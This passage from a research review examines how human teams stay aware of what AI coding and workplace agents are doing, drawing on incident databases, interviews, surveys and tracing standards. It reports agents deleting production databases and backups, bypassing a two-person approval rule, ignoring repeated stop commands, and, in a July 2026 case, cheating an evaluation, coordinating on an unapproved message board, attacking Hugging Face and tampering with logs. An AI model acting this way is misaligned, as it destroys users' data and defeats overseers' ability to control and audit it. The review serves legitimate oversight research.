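Anthropic also stopped showing the model's reasoning text by default. The setting that hides it has the date 12 February 2026 in its name. In early April Boris, again posting as bcherny, wrote that most people didn't look at the text and that the program responded faster when it didn't have to summarize it. Users can turn the summaries back on.

Some developers had relied on the agent's written reasoning. One stopped the agent whenever it went in the wrong direction. Another often realised, while reading, that they had left an instruction out of their prompt. A third had programs that scanned for phrases such as "pre-existing issue" and interrupted the agent automatically. A fourth considered all this unreliable, having often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. That objection applies to the first and third developers, who used the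 reasoning to predict what the agent would do next. It matters less for the second, because the reasoning can show that an instruction is missing even if it doesn't accurately describe what drives the model.

Hiding the text also made it harder to find out whether the agent had changed. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she found that performance on complex tasks had declined around the time the reasoning disappeared. Boris replied that the agent still reasoned as before and that the setting affected only the display. But the setting also kept the raw reasoning out of the transcripts saved on users' own machines, and he thought this had probably influenced the analysis.

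Anthropic had made two other changes in the same period. On 9 February it let a new model decide how long to reason, and on 3 March it lowered the default effort to medium. Anthropic announced the lower effort in a dialog box, but one user noticed it only when the quality of the work fell, and lost about a day fixing the problems. Laurenzo could see that the results were worse and the reasoning text was missing, but could not tell directly from the saved sessions which change was responsible. Boris's explanation came about seven weeks after the date in the setting's name. Users could still find the hidden file names in the record, but the reasoning was missing from both the display and the record.

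### The desktop clean-up

Developers who complained about Claude Code knew what they were missing, but someone who asks an agent to tidy their files may not know what to watch for. One user asked Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing and learned that something was wrong when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

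Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, include this case among 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They attribute it to the agent misreading an ordinary request, and argue that the user could have caught the error if the program had given them the chance. They don't report how long the user took to notice.

During the clean-up, the user didn't know where the agent was working or what individual actions it was taking. The user presumably also misjudged what it could reach, since few people would expect a request to tidy up to put those photographs at risk. The only feedthrough was that the photographs were missing.

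Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 categories of failure. Six of the categories are similar to one or more of Gutwin and Greenberg's elements, which Wang and colleagues don't use.

| Category | What people didn't know or notice | Closest elements | Incidents | Low / high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | What the agent was doing, had done or planned to do | Action, action history, intention | 38 | 19 / 19 |
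| Boundary violation | How far the agent could reach, or that it would do more than they asked | Reach | 261 | 170 / 91 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | That permission for one purpose now covered others | Reach | 44 | 16 / 28 |
| Failure goes undetected | That an error had happened, until it affected later actions or people | Event history | 152 | 114 / 38 |
| Unclear agent role | That an AI was taking part, or in what role | Presence, identity | 88 | 63 / 25 |
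| Unclear provenance | Where content came from and whether a person had checked it | Authorship, artifact history | 224 | 184 / 40 |

An incident can belong to several categories. Low autonomy means a person was involved in each contribution the system made, while high autonomy means the system made decisions and acted on them by itself between the points where a person was involved. Most of the low-autonomy cases concern chatbots and voice assistants rather than agents that work on shared files.

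The categories fit the elements only loosely. Wang and colleagues widened the boundary violation category to include cases in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access. The 261 incidents therefore include some that have little to do with reach, such as an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. None of the categories corresponds to gaze or view. If an agent causes damage because it never opened the right file, a news report will probably describe only the damage.

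### Access that people had misjudged

In two other incidents from the collection, an agent had more access than its task required. At the company PocketOS, a coding agent doing a routine job in a test environment used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also permitted destructive changes to live systems, and the agent deleted the production database and all of its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. A person watching every command could not have reacted in time, so a warning about what the agent could reach would have had to come before the session started.

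The second incident involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 the agent received a bug to fix, along with an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but this access let the agent bypass the rule. It decided to delete an environment and rebuild it, and a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was unavailable in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. Anyone relying on the two-person rule would have misjudged what the agent could do alone. Wang and colleagues observe that the agent had taken over the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. Mira's agent could take her place in the same way, because her account can approve releases of the shop.

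In some cases, awareness would not have been enough. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She could see exactly what it was doing and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued, and she couldn't end the process from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

### Events that people learned of late

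In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises to find out what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt for the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

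The table lists the events alongside what people knew. The dates of the board's use come from Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The dates of the attack, its disclosure and OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's August 2026 incident report and from Fortune.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 July | What the agents did | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 July | 0–6 | About 1,200 agents used the board | |
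| 11–13 July | 4–6 | Some of them attacked Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | 9 | | Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked |
| 20 July | 13 | | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 26 August | 50 | | The investigators published their account of how the agents had worked together |

These are the dates of official findings and announcements, and individual employees may have suspected something earlier. But the victim disclosed the attack publicly four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. According to Greenblatt, the agents had needed only four hours to find a general way to cheat on the evaluation.

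Someone who knew which sandbox one of these agents was in could still have had no idea that it was working with hundreds of others. For a team, an agent's location has to include the places where it leaves and collects information, as well as the machine it runs on. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, longer than the week in which OpenAI placed the incident.

Event history was also hard to reconstruct from the records. One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need about 194 hours to look through 70,000. Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs, so a team can't assume a log is complete if the agents it describes can change it.

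Late discovery also occurs in much smaller systems. The next table gives four cases from Wang and colleagues' collection.

| What the agent did | What people didn't notice | When they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions on the discussion site Reddit | That a language model was writing the comments, which readers upvoted | After about a week, when an engineer identified the account |
| Moved funds out of a cryptocurrency wallet | The instructions waiting to run | After about $106,200 had gone |
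| Exported 45,000 customer records from a financial firm | The export, which needed nobody's approval | After the data had left, when the system logged it |
| Wrote a login check that let in the wrong people | The reversed logic | After more than 170 apps had gone out with it |

In the last three cases, a record existed early enough to act on: the queued instructions, the request for the export and the faulty code. Nothing prompted people to look at these records earlier, so they learned of the problem from its effects. Replit's coding agent did tell a company's founder about deleting his production database, but only afterwards.

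### From single cases to frequency

One well-documented case is enough to show that people don't always notice. The PocketOS case shows that an access token can allow far more than its purpose suggests, and the Hugging Face incident shows that a large, technically expert company can take a week after an attack to connect it with its own agents. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, because nobody has counted the sessions in which people knew what they needed to know.

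Wang and colleagues also say that their counts describe the published record, not how common each failure is. That record has gaps. They compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one database and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. They also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 entries that their search had not selected, and 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of categories is more reliable than the counts.

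Public incident databases also favour some kinds of failure over others. They include an incident when it has caused harm or controversy and someone has written about it. What the user could see at the time is among the details these reports record least consistently. That may be why limited visibility is the smallest of the 12 categories, since a reporter can more easily confirm that a database was deleted than what was on someone's screen an hour earlier.

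The complaints about Claude Code have a different bias, because people who miss the file names have more reason to post than people who never read them. The thread is therefore useful for learning what the names were good for, but it can't be used to test Boris's claim that most users preferred the new display. Both kinds of source probably leave out minor failures of awareness between colleagues. If Tom loses a morning because the agent rewrote the function he was editing, he will probably mention it to Mira and get on with his work.

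## Field studies and surveys: what teams say they can and cannot follow

Interviews and surveys can reveal small failures like Tom's lost morning because researchers ask people about ordinary work instead of waiting for someone to report damage. The answers still depend on what people noticed and remember.

### An agent with its own account

Mira's agent worked under her name, but *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies Team Agent, which developers at Google gave a service account, a type of account that belongs to a program instead of a person. They added the agent to the group chats, shared documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. People could call on it by tagging it, and it could also act unprompted, for example by filing a bug after reading a discussion. Over five months, users and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns.

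In June and July 2026, researchers who worked at the same company but had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 of its users from 11 teams. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews show what kinds of problem occurred but not how common they were.

With a separate account, colleagues can tell the agent's comments from Mira's. But the account name is less useful than a person's name would be, because colleagues can't tell from it what to expect of the agent. Interviewees compared the agent to a coding utility, a new hire, a "failing apprentice" and a puppy. One team gave it a name and female pronouns. One interviewee pointed out that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rare in people, so the usual ways of judging a colleague's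 competence didn't work.

The account name also doesn't show who gave the agent its task. Several people may have instructed it, and when it acts on its own initiative, there may be no such person. A teammate who finds an odd comment from the agent can therefore see which account wrote it without knowing whom to ask about it. One interviewee compared the agent to an intern who takes orders from nine people. The same interviewee had told it to respond less often and it replied "Sure", but the interviewee couldn't find where its memory had changed.

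Some complaints were about too much information. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it mistook differences between versions of a document for contradictions and left comments asking people to fix them. Interviewees called such documents "polluted". One morning, developers arrived to a string of notifications and lost time working through them. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that, according to one interviewee, nobody ever opened.

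The developers could see who had written each comment and where, but had no quick way to see that many of the comments came from the same misunderstanding. Qadri and colleagues add that when the agent made cascading edits in a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to isolate, audit or undo them. If a display grouped an agent's changes by the run that produced them, a team could read thirty comments as one event and reject them together.

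The agent's emoji reactions caused a different problem. In a work chat, a colleague's emoji often means that somebody has seen a request or is dealing with it. Team Agent also reacted with emoji, and one interviewee found that people had stopped answering requests for help because they assumed someone was handling them. They had noticed the reaction but drawn the wrong conclusion about action and intention.

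### When the agent watches the team

An agent that joins a team's conversations has to read them, so it can observe the team just as the team can observe it. One interviewee said that Team Agent felt like "big brother". It sometimes sent people private messages about their tone, a feature its developers had added to encourage healthy communication. One interviewee then felt obliged to be positive all the time. Another suspected that the team was using its chat less. Some people moved conversations into private chats without the agent, in one case to discuss hiring, so colleagues outside those chats could no longer see them.

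The privacy objection is that an agent needs to observe people to help them, and they may not want it to. Qadri and colleagues reply in part that Team Agent collected and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems. They think its active participation and friendly persona drew attention to surveillance. The concern can still be reasonable, because people may have thought little about what the older systems stored until an agent in the chat began to comment on it.

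Displaying an agent's work raises a similar objection. Mira's session log contains her instructions and corrections, and perhaps her admission that she doesn't understand the retry code. If Tom could read all of it, he would learn as much about Mira as about the agent. A list of planned steps and changed files would give him most of what he needs and intrude less on her.

Team Agent's developers had provided several controls. The table compares them with the difficulties that interviewees described.

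| Control | What it does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent agreement | Each member signs it before the agent joins the team | One person still felt that others had imposed the agent on them |
| Folder and document settings | An administrator sets the agent's default access, and members can grant more | The agent posted a link to an unfinished poster from a team folder |
| Direct-message list | The agent can start private chats only with people on the list | One person didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to such messages |
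| #NoAgent tag | The agent doesn't read a message, document or bug with this tag | None described, but somebody has to remember to add it |
| Separate private chats | What a person tells the agent privately stays out of the group chat | The agent couldn't use private information to help the group |

The poster incident shows that an agent's reach includes both what it can open and who it can share that with. The poster's owner had left it in the team's folder but didn't want anyone to see it yet. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, the agent shared the link. A human colleague with the same access might have guessed that it wasn't ready. Teams that used one agent across several chats also worried that something it learned in a chat of 20 people would turn up in a chat of 1,500.

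Stricter rules would prevent some of these disclosures but also make the agent less useful. One interviewee wanted to tell it things in confidence, as they would a project manager, and have it act on them discreetly. Another said that even engineers sometimes couldn't agree on what to share widely. Qadri and colleagues suggest that teams agree on a code of conduct for agents and keep some spaces for humans only. This would help, but people would also need to see what the agent has read. The controls in the table limit its access without showing how it has used that access.

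### A goal file that outlives its goal

Teams often write goals and plans in files for agents to use. Lindley and colleagues argue that such a file can stay the same while its meaning for the work changes. They use the term coordination continuity for how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses. The idea draws on research into common ground, the understanding people in a conversation assume they share, and articulation work, the effort of fitting separate pieces of work together.

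Lindley and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, developed the idea from earlier research and three settings.

| Setting | Period in 2026 | Evidence | What became hard to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scientific team with a shared repository | March to June | Two group and four individual interviews, five observed sessions, selected chat transcripts | The reasons behind analyses that one person passed to another |
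| Machine-learning research team | February to June | A workshop, seven interviews and a follow-up survey | Differences in how members understood the same goal between meetings |
| The authors' own repository, the Assembly | March to October | Their own reflections, meeting transcripts and stored files | Whether stored goals still applied |

Their example from the Assembly is a meeting with an engineering stakeholder. The team wrote the purpose of the meeting in a goal file. A team member used an agent to turn the goal file into a plan, and another agent used the plan to generate a presentation. At each step, somebody had judged the file good enough to act on. But the team could then revise the presentation without updating the goal or the plan, and after the meeting both files would probably be out of date. An agent that opened the goal file a month later would find nothing in it to show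 that the meeting was over.

Lindley and colleagues therefore distinguish a stored item from its current status. A goal may be current or historical, the team may have kept to a plan or replaced it, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. In terms of workspace awareness, the file records an intention somebody once had, but a teammate also needs to know whether anyone still has it.

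Access to history is not the same as awareness, because awareness is defined as understanding. The cases suggest three reasons why people with access to a record still lack that understanding.

- Nobody looked. The scientific team's repository didn't highlight changes, and its members did not always check it for updates. Agents also failed to bring up relevant earlier work reliably.
- The record was incomplete. The team often gathered around one screen to discuss what to ask the agent, but much of the discussion that led them to agree never reached the repository.
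- The record was out of date. The Assembly's goals often stayed fixed while the team's thinking moved on. Later discussions were in the transcripts of 186 meetings, where it would take a long search to find the remark that had changed a goal.

Only the first is a clear case of access without awareness. More access won't help when nobody wrote down the reasons. The scientific team's handoffs preserved what Tam and Greenberg call outcome history but lost cognitive history, the reasoning behind a change.

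The scientific team also had a way to find out where its members' understanding differed, which it called a question loop. Before the work began, an agent asked structured questions one at a time. Three team members gave three different answers to one question, although they all used the same repository. This is good evidence that sharing files hadn't given them a shared understanding, but Lindley and colleagues don't report whether the repository contained the answer.

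They describe their cases as illustrative and have not tested the framework. They used AI in the analysis, and one of the cases is their own working environment. No team worked without a repository for comparison, so the cases can't show how much the files helped or how much better people would have done with a display of recent changes.

Members of the machine-learning team reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis, widening the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. The team relied on weekly and fortnightly meetings to correct misunderstandings, and much more could now happen between meetings. Lindley and colleagues suggest that systems prompt people to check their shared understanding before an important step, such as a handoff or a hard-to-undo action. They also want systems to show what is in an agent's context window, which would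 address the view element of workspace awareness.

### Agents that somebody else started

In a shared document, teammates can see more of each other's agents. For *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) gave a prototype editor to 30 people in 14 teams for a week, most of them from universities. The teams worked on their own documents or wrote an essay about AI in daily life.

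The editor had three kinds of shared object. An agent profile described an agent's role and skills. A task list contained instructions that people could run by hand or set to run automatically. Comments held the agents' responses, so an agent could suggest text but not change the document. Everyone could see and edit all the profiles and tasks. Each profile kept a log of the agent's task runs, with times, the passages the agent had selected and its reasons for commenting.

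People treated the profiles as personal territory. Of the 11 changes to existing agents, ten were made by the person who had created the agent. People also ran tasks by hand 113 times, and in 84.7% of those runs they had created the task themselves. One participant said, "I considered his agents to be him." Others said they knew what to expect from an agent they had made and didn't want to find it changed.

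Participants shared the results much more freely. People could use text that an agent had suggested in a comment thread someone else started, and they did so in 48 of the 136 logged uses of such suggestions (35%). Many participants were also happy to use an agent that a colleague had created. So people connected an agent's identity with its creator but treated its output as the team's.

Participants found automatic tasks harder to follow, such as those that started after two minutes without activity or when the last person left the document. One participant thought a task had produced nothing and found the result only later. Another disliked the idea of an agent working while nobody was there. But a third used automatic tasks to get a summary of what had happened since their last visit.

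Most participants preferred to select a passage and ask an agent about it in a comment, which let them know where the answer would appear and what had prompted it. Comments from document-wide tasks could appear anywhere, including off screen, and people complained that there were too many. Lehmann and colleagues suggest giving agents a visible presence in the document, similar to the coloured cursors that show where people are typing.

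The prototype made action, location and authorship easier to perceive than most channels, since every contribution appeared in a comment beside the relevant text. The study also used gpt-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, and lasted a week, which is a short time for a team to settle its habits.

### Code gets a closer look than some actions

Mira can review the code her agent wrote, but she has to check its actions, such as reading a password file, separately, for instance when the agent asks for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents about both kinds of check. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Most of the developers lived in the United States,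 and 79.2% used Claude Code.

About half of respondents (52%) carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The survey also asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to the internet or other services. The table shows how many often did this for at least one type.

| Developers | Often approved at least one type without close review |
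|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of an incident or risky practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such knowledge | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance, so people who review code carefully don't necessarily approve actions carefully. A plausible explanation from Wu and colleagues is that reviewers can reread a code change, whereas approving an action means predicting its effects, often in the middle of a task.

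The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who often approved just one of the seven types of action without close review, and that type might be harmless web searches. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external APIs or connected tools. Wu and colleagues accept that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions.

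Surprisingly, developers who knew of incidents approved actions less carefully, and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't tell whether the knowledge or the less careful approval came first. Some developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead of studying each request. In the survey, 57% said they watched and intervened when necessary.

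A record of actions would let people check later what they had approved in a hurry, but only 20% of respondents reported logging or auditing agent actions. Many tools save a session log automatically, so the figure probably reflects people's habits more than whether a record exists. When asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 35% of those whose answers the researchers coded wanted to see more of what agents did and why, and 34% wanted tighter limits on what agents could do. One respondent asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

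Respondents also differed widely in how much freedom they gave agents. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. If Tom wants to guess how closely someone supervised the payment fix, knowing that Mira was in charge will probably help him more than knowing that the task was a bug fix. About 70% of the variation remained unexplained, so he could still guess wrong even if he knew both.

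### Choosing what to check

Nobody can inspect every line and action for long, so people have to choose where to look. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produced, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

In the Team Agent interviews, people differed in how closely they followed the agent. One person watched its every action because it had not yet earned their trust. Another lost trust in it early and began ignoring it. A third person's team avoided having to follow every action by limiting the agent to low-risk tasks in a separate chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

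*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analyses what four experienced developers, all prominent early users of coding agents, had written about their work, along with a recording of one live session. These developers reviewed risky changes more thoroughly and decided in advance what would count as evidence that a change worked. One of them, Peter Steinberger, concentrated on the overall structure of the software and checked selected parts of the agent's work.

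Spot checks only work if the person knows enough to choose well what to check. Someone who sees that Mira's agent used the payment company's test system can check what it did there. If the display shows only four changed files, that person may never think to check the test payment. Spot checks are meant to save people from following the details, but they still require a rough overview of the agent's actions, location and reach.

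The four developers' accounts are detailed, but they come from experts who write publicly about their methods. They also describe work in 2025, before agents became as reliable as they are now. Ververs and colleagues followed these accounts with a survey of 242 people in August and September 2026. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. Tom can learn from this whom to hold responsible, but not what Mira checked.

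### The task-giver's view and the teammate's

Wu and colleagues' survey mostly describes task-givers, who start agents, watch them and approve their actions. Only 21% said they relied on another developer when reviewing agent-written code, though the sample includes many freelancers, who may have no colleagues to ask. Half of all respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes.

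People's instructions to agents also focus on the agent's own user. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent, each for a different project, and sorted the rules into 15 kinds of behaviour. Several concern communication, such as reporting actions and progress, asking for help and presenting a plan for approval, but only with the agent's user. Other rules ask for readable code that follows the project's conventions, which also helps teammates, but only once the code reaches them. None of the 15 kinds involves telling a colleague that work on their file has begun.

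The other studies come closer to the teammate's position. In the shared documents, people came across comments from agents that others had set to work. Anyone in the chat could give Team Agent a task and everyone saw its replies, so its users were often both task-givers and teammates. Teammates complained of interruptions, unwanted disclosures and false signs that somebody was helping, whereas respondents to the developer survey described the strain of supervising their own agents.

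Self-reports are good evidence of what people find uncomfortable or tiring, such as feeling watched by an agent. They don't establish whether the team actually uses its chat less. The company's message records could help show that, but Qadri and colleagues studied only what people said.

Self-reports are much weaker evidence of awareness because people can't report what they failed to notice. If a researcher asked Tom the morning after the fix whether he could follow the agent's work, he might well say yes, because he has read the message and compared the files and doesn't know that he missed an approach the agent abandoned. Mira might also overrate her knowledge if she approved half the commands without reading them. Conversely, someone who complains that they can't keep up may know everything their own task requires.

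A field study could test this by asking both of them specific questions, such as which files the agent changed, which outside services it used and what it was still going to do. Researchers could then compare the answers with the session log, much as laboratory studies measure comprehension. Lehmann and colleagues had interaction logs and interviews for almost all of their teams, but they used them to study ownership and use, not whether people knew what their colleagues' agents had done.

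## Product and protocol documents: which elements current tools record and show

Without a stored record of the agent's work, no one can check what Mira and Tom know against the session log, and no tool can automatically show Tom the same facts. Standards and product documentation show which facts tools store as of late 2026. This section covers whether a system records each element, whether the task-giver can open the record, and whether an interface shows it to the whole team.

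### A tracing standard

Engineers use tracing, a step-by-step record of what a program does, to find faults. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common names for the fields in these records, so one company's monitoring tool can read another's data. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end time. An agent session produces one span for the whole run, with spans beneath it for model requests and tool calls.

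The span for the run identifies the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* call for its name, identifier, version and description when available, along with the model and a conversation identifier. The spans for tool calls contain less information. The table shows how the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies to the one of the agent's six API calls that created a test payment.

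| Field | Value | When a tool stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 18:24:07.310 to 18:24:07.842 | Always |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | Always |
| gen_ai.tool.name | create_test_payment | Recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.description | Creates a payment in the test system | Recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.type | extension | Recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_0017 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | amount 49.00, currency EUR | Only if somebody opts in |
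| gen_ai.tool.call.result | payment test_7731, succeeded | Only if somebody opts in |

A teammate who finds this payment the next morning needs to know that Mira's agent created it at 18:24 as a €49 test while fixing the double-payment bug. The time and the action are in the basic record. The agent's name is in the span for the whole run, so a program has to connect that span to the basic record. The amount is in the optional arguments, and the bug appears only in the text sent to the model, which OpenTelemetry advises tools not to store by default. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of fields for generative AI, has no field for the person who started the task, in this case Mira. A team can add its own field, but other companies' tools won't recognise it.

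Without the arguments, the agent's 38 file reads would all look alike, and so would its seven edits. Tom could learn from such a trace that the agent had edited a file at 18:40, but not that the file was his. Claude Code's users could open the details behind its count of files, but this trace contains no such details unless someone opted in.

With the optional fields switched on, a trace can also record an agent's view, because one field holds the messages sent to the model, in order. Tools may shorten these messages before storing them. The record matters because an agent's view can change while nobody is working. According to Anthropic, two versions of Claude Code have, since 30 October, summarised a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens (short units of text) if the user leaves it idle, and may use the summary when the user returns.

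Intention is also recorded mostly in the optional text. Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, proposed a separate "plan" operation with no new fields. By August, TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, listed planning among the standard's operations. The proposed span would show when the agent planned and for how long, but not the steps it planned. OpenTelemetry still classed the conventions as "in development" then and had moved them to their own repository, so the details may change.

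Honeycomb sells a monitoring service that displays traces of agent activity on a timeline, and it explains how to send the service data from Claude Code. Mira and Tom could both use the timeline if they had accounts, but they would have to open it themselves. Monitoring tools also usually receive a span only after the operation ends, so a trace is better for seeing what an agent did recently than what it is doing now.

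### A collaboration protocol

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) of Brightbeam AI define a common format for work that people and agents do together. Unlike OpenTelemetry's fields, the format includes a place for the person who gave the agent its task. They consider version 0.2, a public draft from June 2026, ready for experiments and early pilots, and have published two working implementations.

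| Record | Main fields | Elements it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Members, their roles, tasks, operating mode | Presence |
| Participant | Type, role, capabilities, permissions | Identity, reach |
| Task | Who delegated it, who has it, its kind, input and state | Identity, action, part of intention |
| Artefact | Who produced it, content, cited sources, version | Authorship, artifact, artifact history |
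| Evidence entry | An accepted message, with its sender and time | Event history, action history |

If the shop used CHAP, Mira's request would create a task with her as the delegator and the agent as the assignee. At 19:00 Tom's software could fetch the workspace's current tasks and show him that an agent was working on double payments, but it might not show which files the agent was changing. The agent's 60 actions could leave as few as three entries, for creating, starting and completing the task. Shahid and colleagues deliberately leave the detail of tool calls to other systems. An artefact can cite a tool call by its hash, a short code computed from the content, so that somebody can later check whether the cited record has been altered.

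When a reviewer changes an agent's draft, CHAP's review extension stores the differences and the reviewer's reason. It can also store whether the reviewer replaced the agent's decision or kept it and only improved the wording. In Tam and Greenberg's terms, this is cognitive history. By contrast, an ordinary artefact has no separate field for the agent's reasons, although its content may include them.

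These records can show who approved something without showing what that person knew. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP can't protect against a person who approves an artefact without reading it, or an agent that invents a citation. Tom therefore couldn't conclude from Mira's recorded approval that she had noticed the removed check.

CHAP defines messages and records but leaves the screens to the developers who build on it. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) presents a concept, not a working system, in which colleagues share a workspace and can see who contributed each idea and the evidence behind it. Work enters the shared space only when its author submits it, so Tom would still have seen nothing at 19:00.

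### Identity directories

A company directory lists the accounts that can use the company's systems. An agent identity directory, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, gives agents entries too. The payment agent could then work under its own identity instead of Mira's. Its entry might resemble CHAP's participant record, which contains an agent's type, role, capabilities, permissions and status, plus the keys that prove a message came from it. CHAP doesn't require a particular identity system, because many companies already have their own.

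A directory shows identity well, and also reach if it lists permissions. It is a poor source for action or location, because an agent's entry can stay the same whether the agent is idle or deleting a database. A list of permissions can also mislead if it describes only what each permission is for, because a permission can allow much more than that, as the PocketOS token did.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) classes agent IDs as infrastructure that works "behind the scenes". Administrators can look up an agent's entry, but other team members benefit only if the tools they already use show the agent's name beside its changes. Team Agent's users had this information but still couldn't always tell who had asked for the work.

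### A list of running sessions

Agent view, a screen in Claude Code that Anthropic released as a research preview in May 2026, is closer to a display of presence. It groups background sessions by status, such as needing input, working or finished. Each row shows the session's name, age and a one-line summary, and sometimes a link to a pull request.

According to Anthropic, the text in a working agent's row comes from the session's recent output and changes at most every 15 seconds. A small language model writes a new summary at the end of each turn and every few minutes during a long one. Users can open a panel with the latest result or question, or enter the full conversation. If Mira had three agents running on her computer, she could see at once which one was waiting for her. Because a model writes the summaries, she has the same reasons to check them as to check an agent's closing report.

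The list contains only the background sessions that Mira started, and Tom's copy contains only his. Sessions open in another terminal don't appear until the user moves them to the background, and subagents (helper agents that a session starts) don't get their own rows. Anthropic is filling some of these gaps for the task-giver. On 3 November it added a notice that appears when an automatic permission check gives no answer about a subagent's action. Previously, the main view showed nothing in these cases. Three days later it added a list of finished subagents within each session.

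A script can also read session states, so a team of four could combine their lists on one page, but they would have to build the page themselves and agree on what to share.

### Visible plans and actions

Many products show the agent's steps as well as its status. Feng and colleagues examined 22 systems, including Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT Agent and several research prototypes. They chose systems that use tools, work interactively in several steps, and are either open to the public or documented in detail. They collected screenshots and grouped similar interface features into six design patterns.

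One of these patterns is visible thoughts, plans and actions, which a user can follow live or afterwards. It covers intention, action and action history. Some of the systems also let the user edit the plan before the agent starts. Feng and colleagues write that many developers have made agents' thoughts visible, while few show the health of a sandbox, such as its age or signs that activity has leaked out of it. They don't count the systems that follow each pattern, and a count would describe only their hand-picked sample.

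Two other patterns concern less visible elements. Editable memory lets people inspect some of the information an agent may use, which is part of its view. A sandbox label gives them some information about its reach. But all six patterns are for the agent's user, and none shows the work to a colleague.

Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should require the patterns even where they already make products easier to use, because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure. The changes to Claude Code, one of the 22 systems, support their concern that visibility can disappear. But Feng and colleagues also share Anthropic's worry that too much detail can overwhelm people.

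### Coverage of the sixteen entries

The next table compares the two standards and agent view. "Default" means a tool following OpenTelemetry's recommendations stores the information without anyone opting in. "In the session" means the task-giver has to open the conversation to find it.

| Element | OpenTelemetry | CHAP | Agent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Default | Members and task states | Shown |
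| Identity | Default, without the task-giver | Agent and task-giver | Session name |
| Authorship | Default | Producer of each artefact | Linked pull requests |
| Action | Default, tool name only | Reported progress | One-line summary |
| Intention | Opt-in | The assigned task | Only if the summary mentions it |
| Artifact | Opt-in | Submitted artefacts | Linked pull requests |
| Location | Opt-in | Workspace only | Project folder |
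| Gaze | Opt-in | Cited sources only | In the session |
| View | Opt-in | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reach | Opt-in, list of tools only | Declared permissions | Not covered |
| Action history (how) | Default, tool names only | Reported steps | In the session |
| Artifact history | Opt-in | Versions of each artefact | In the session |
| Event history | Default | Time of each message | In the session |
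| Presence history | Default | Joining and leaving | Length of each run |
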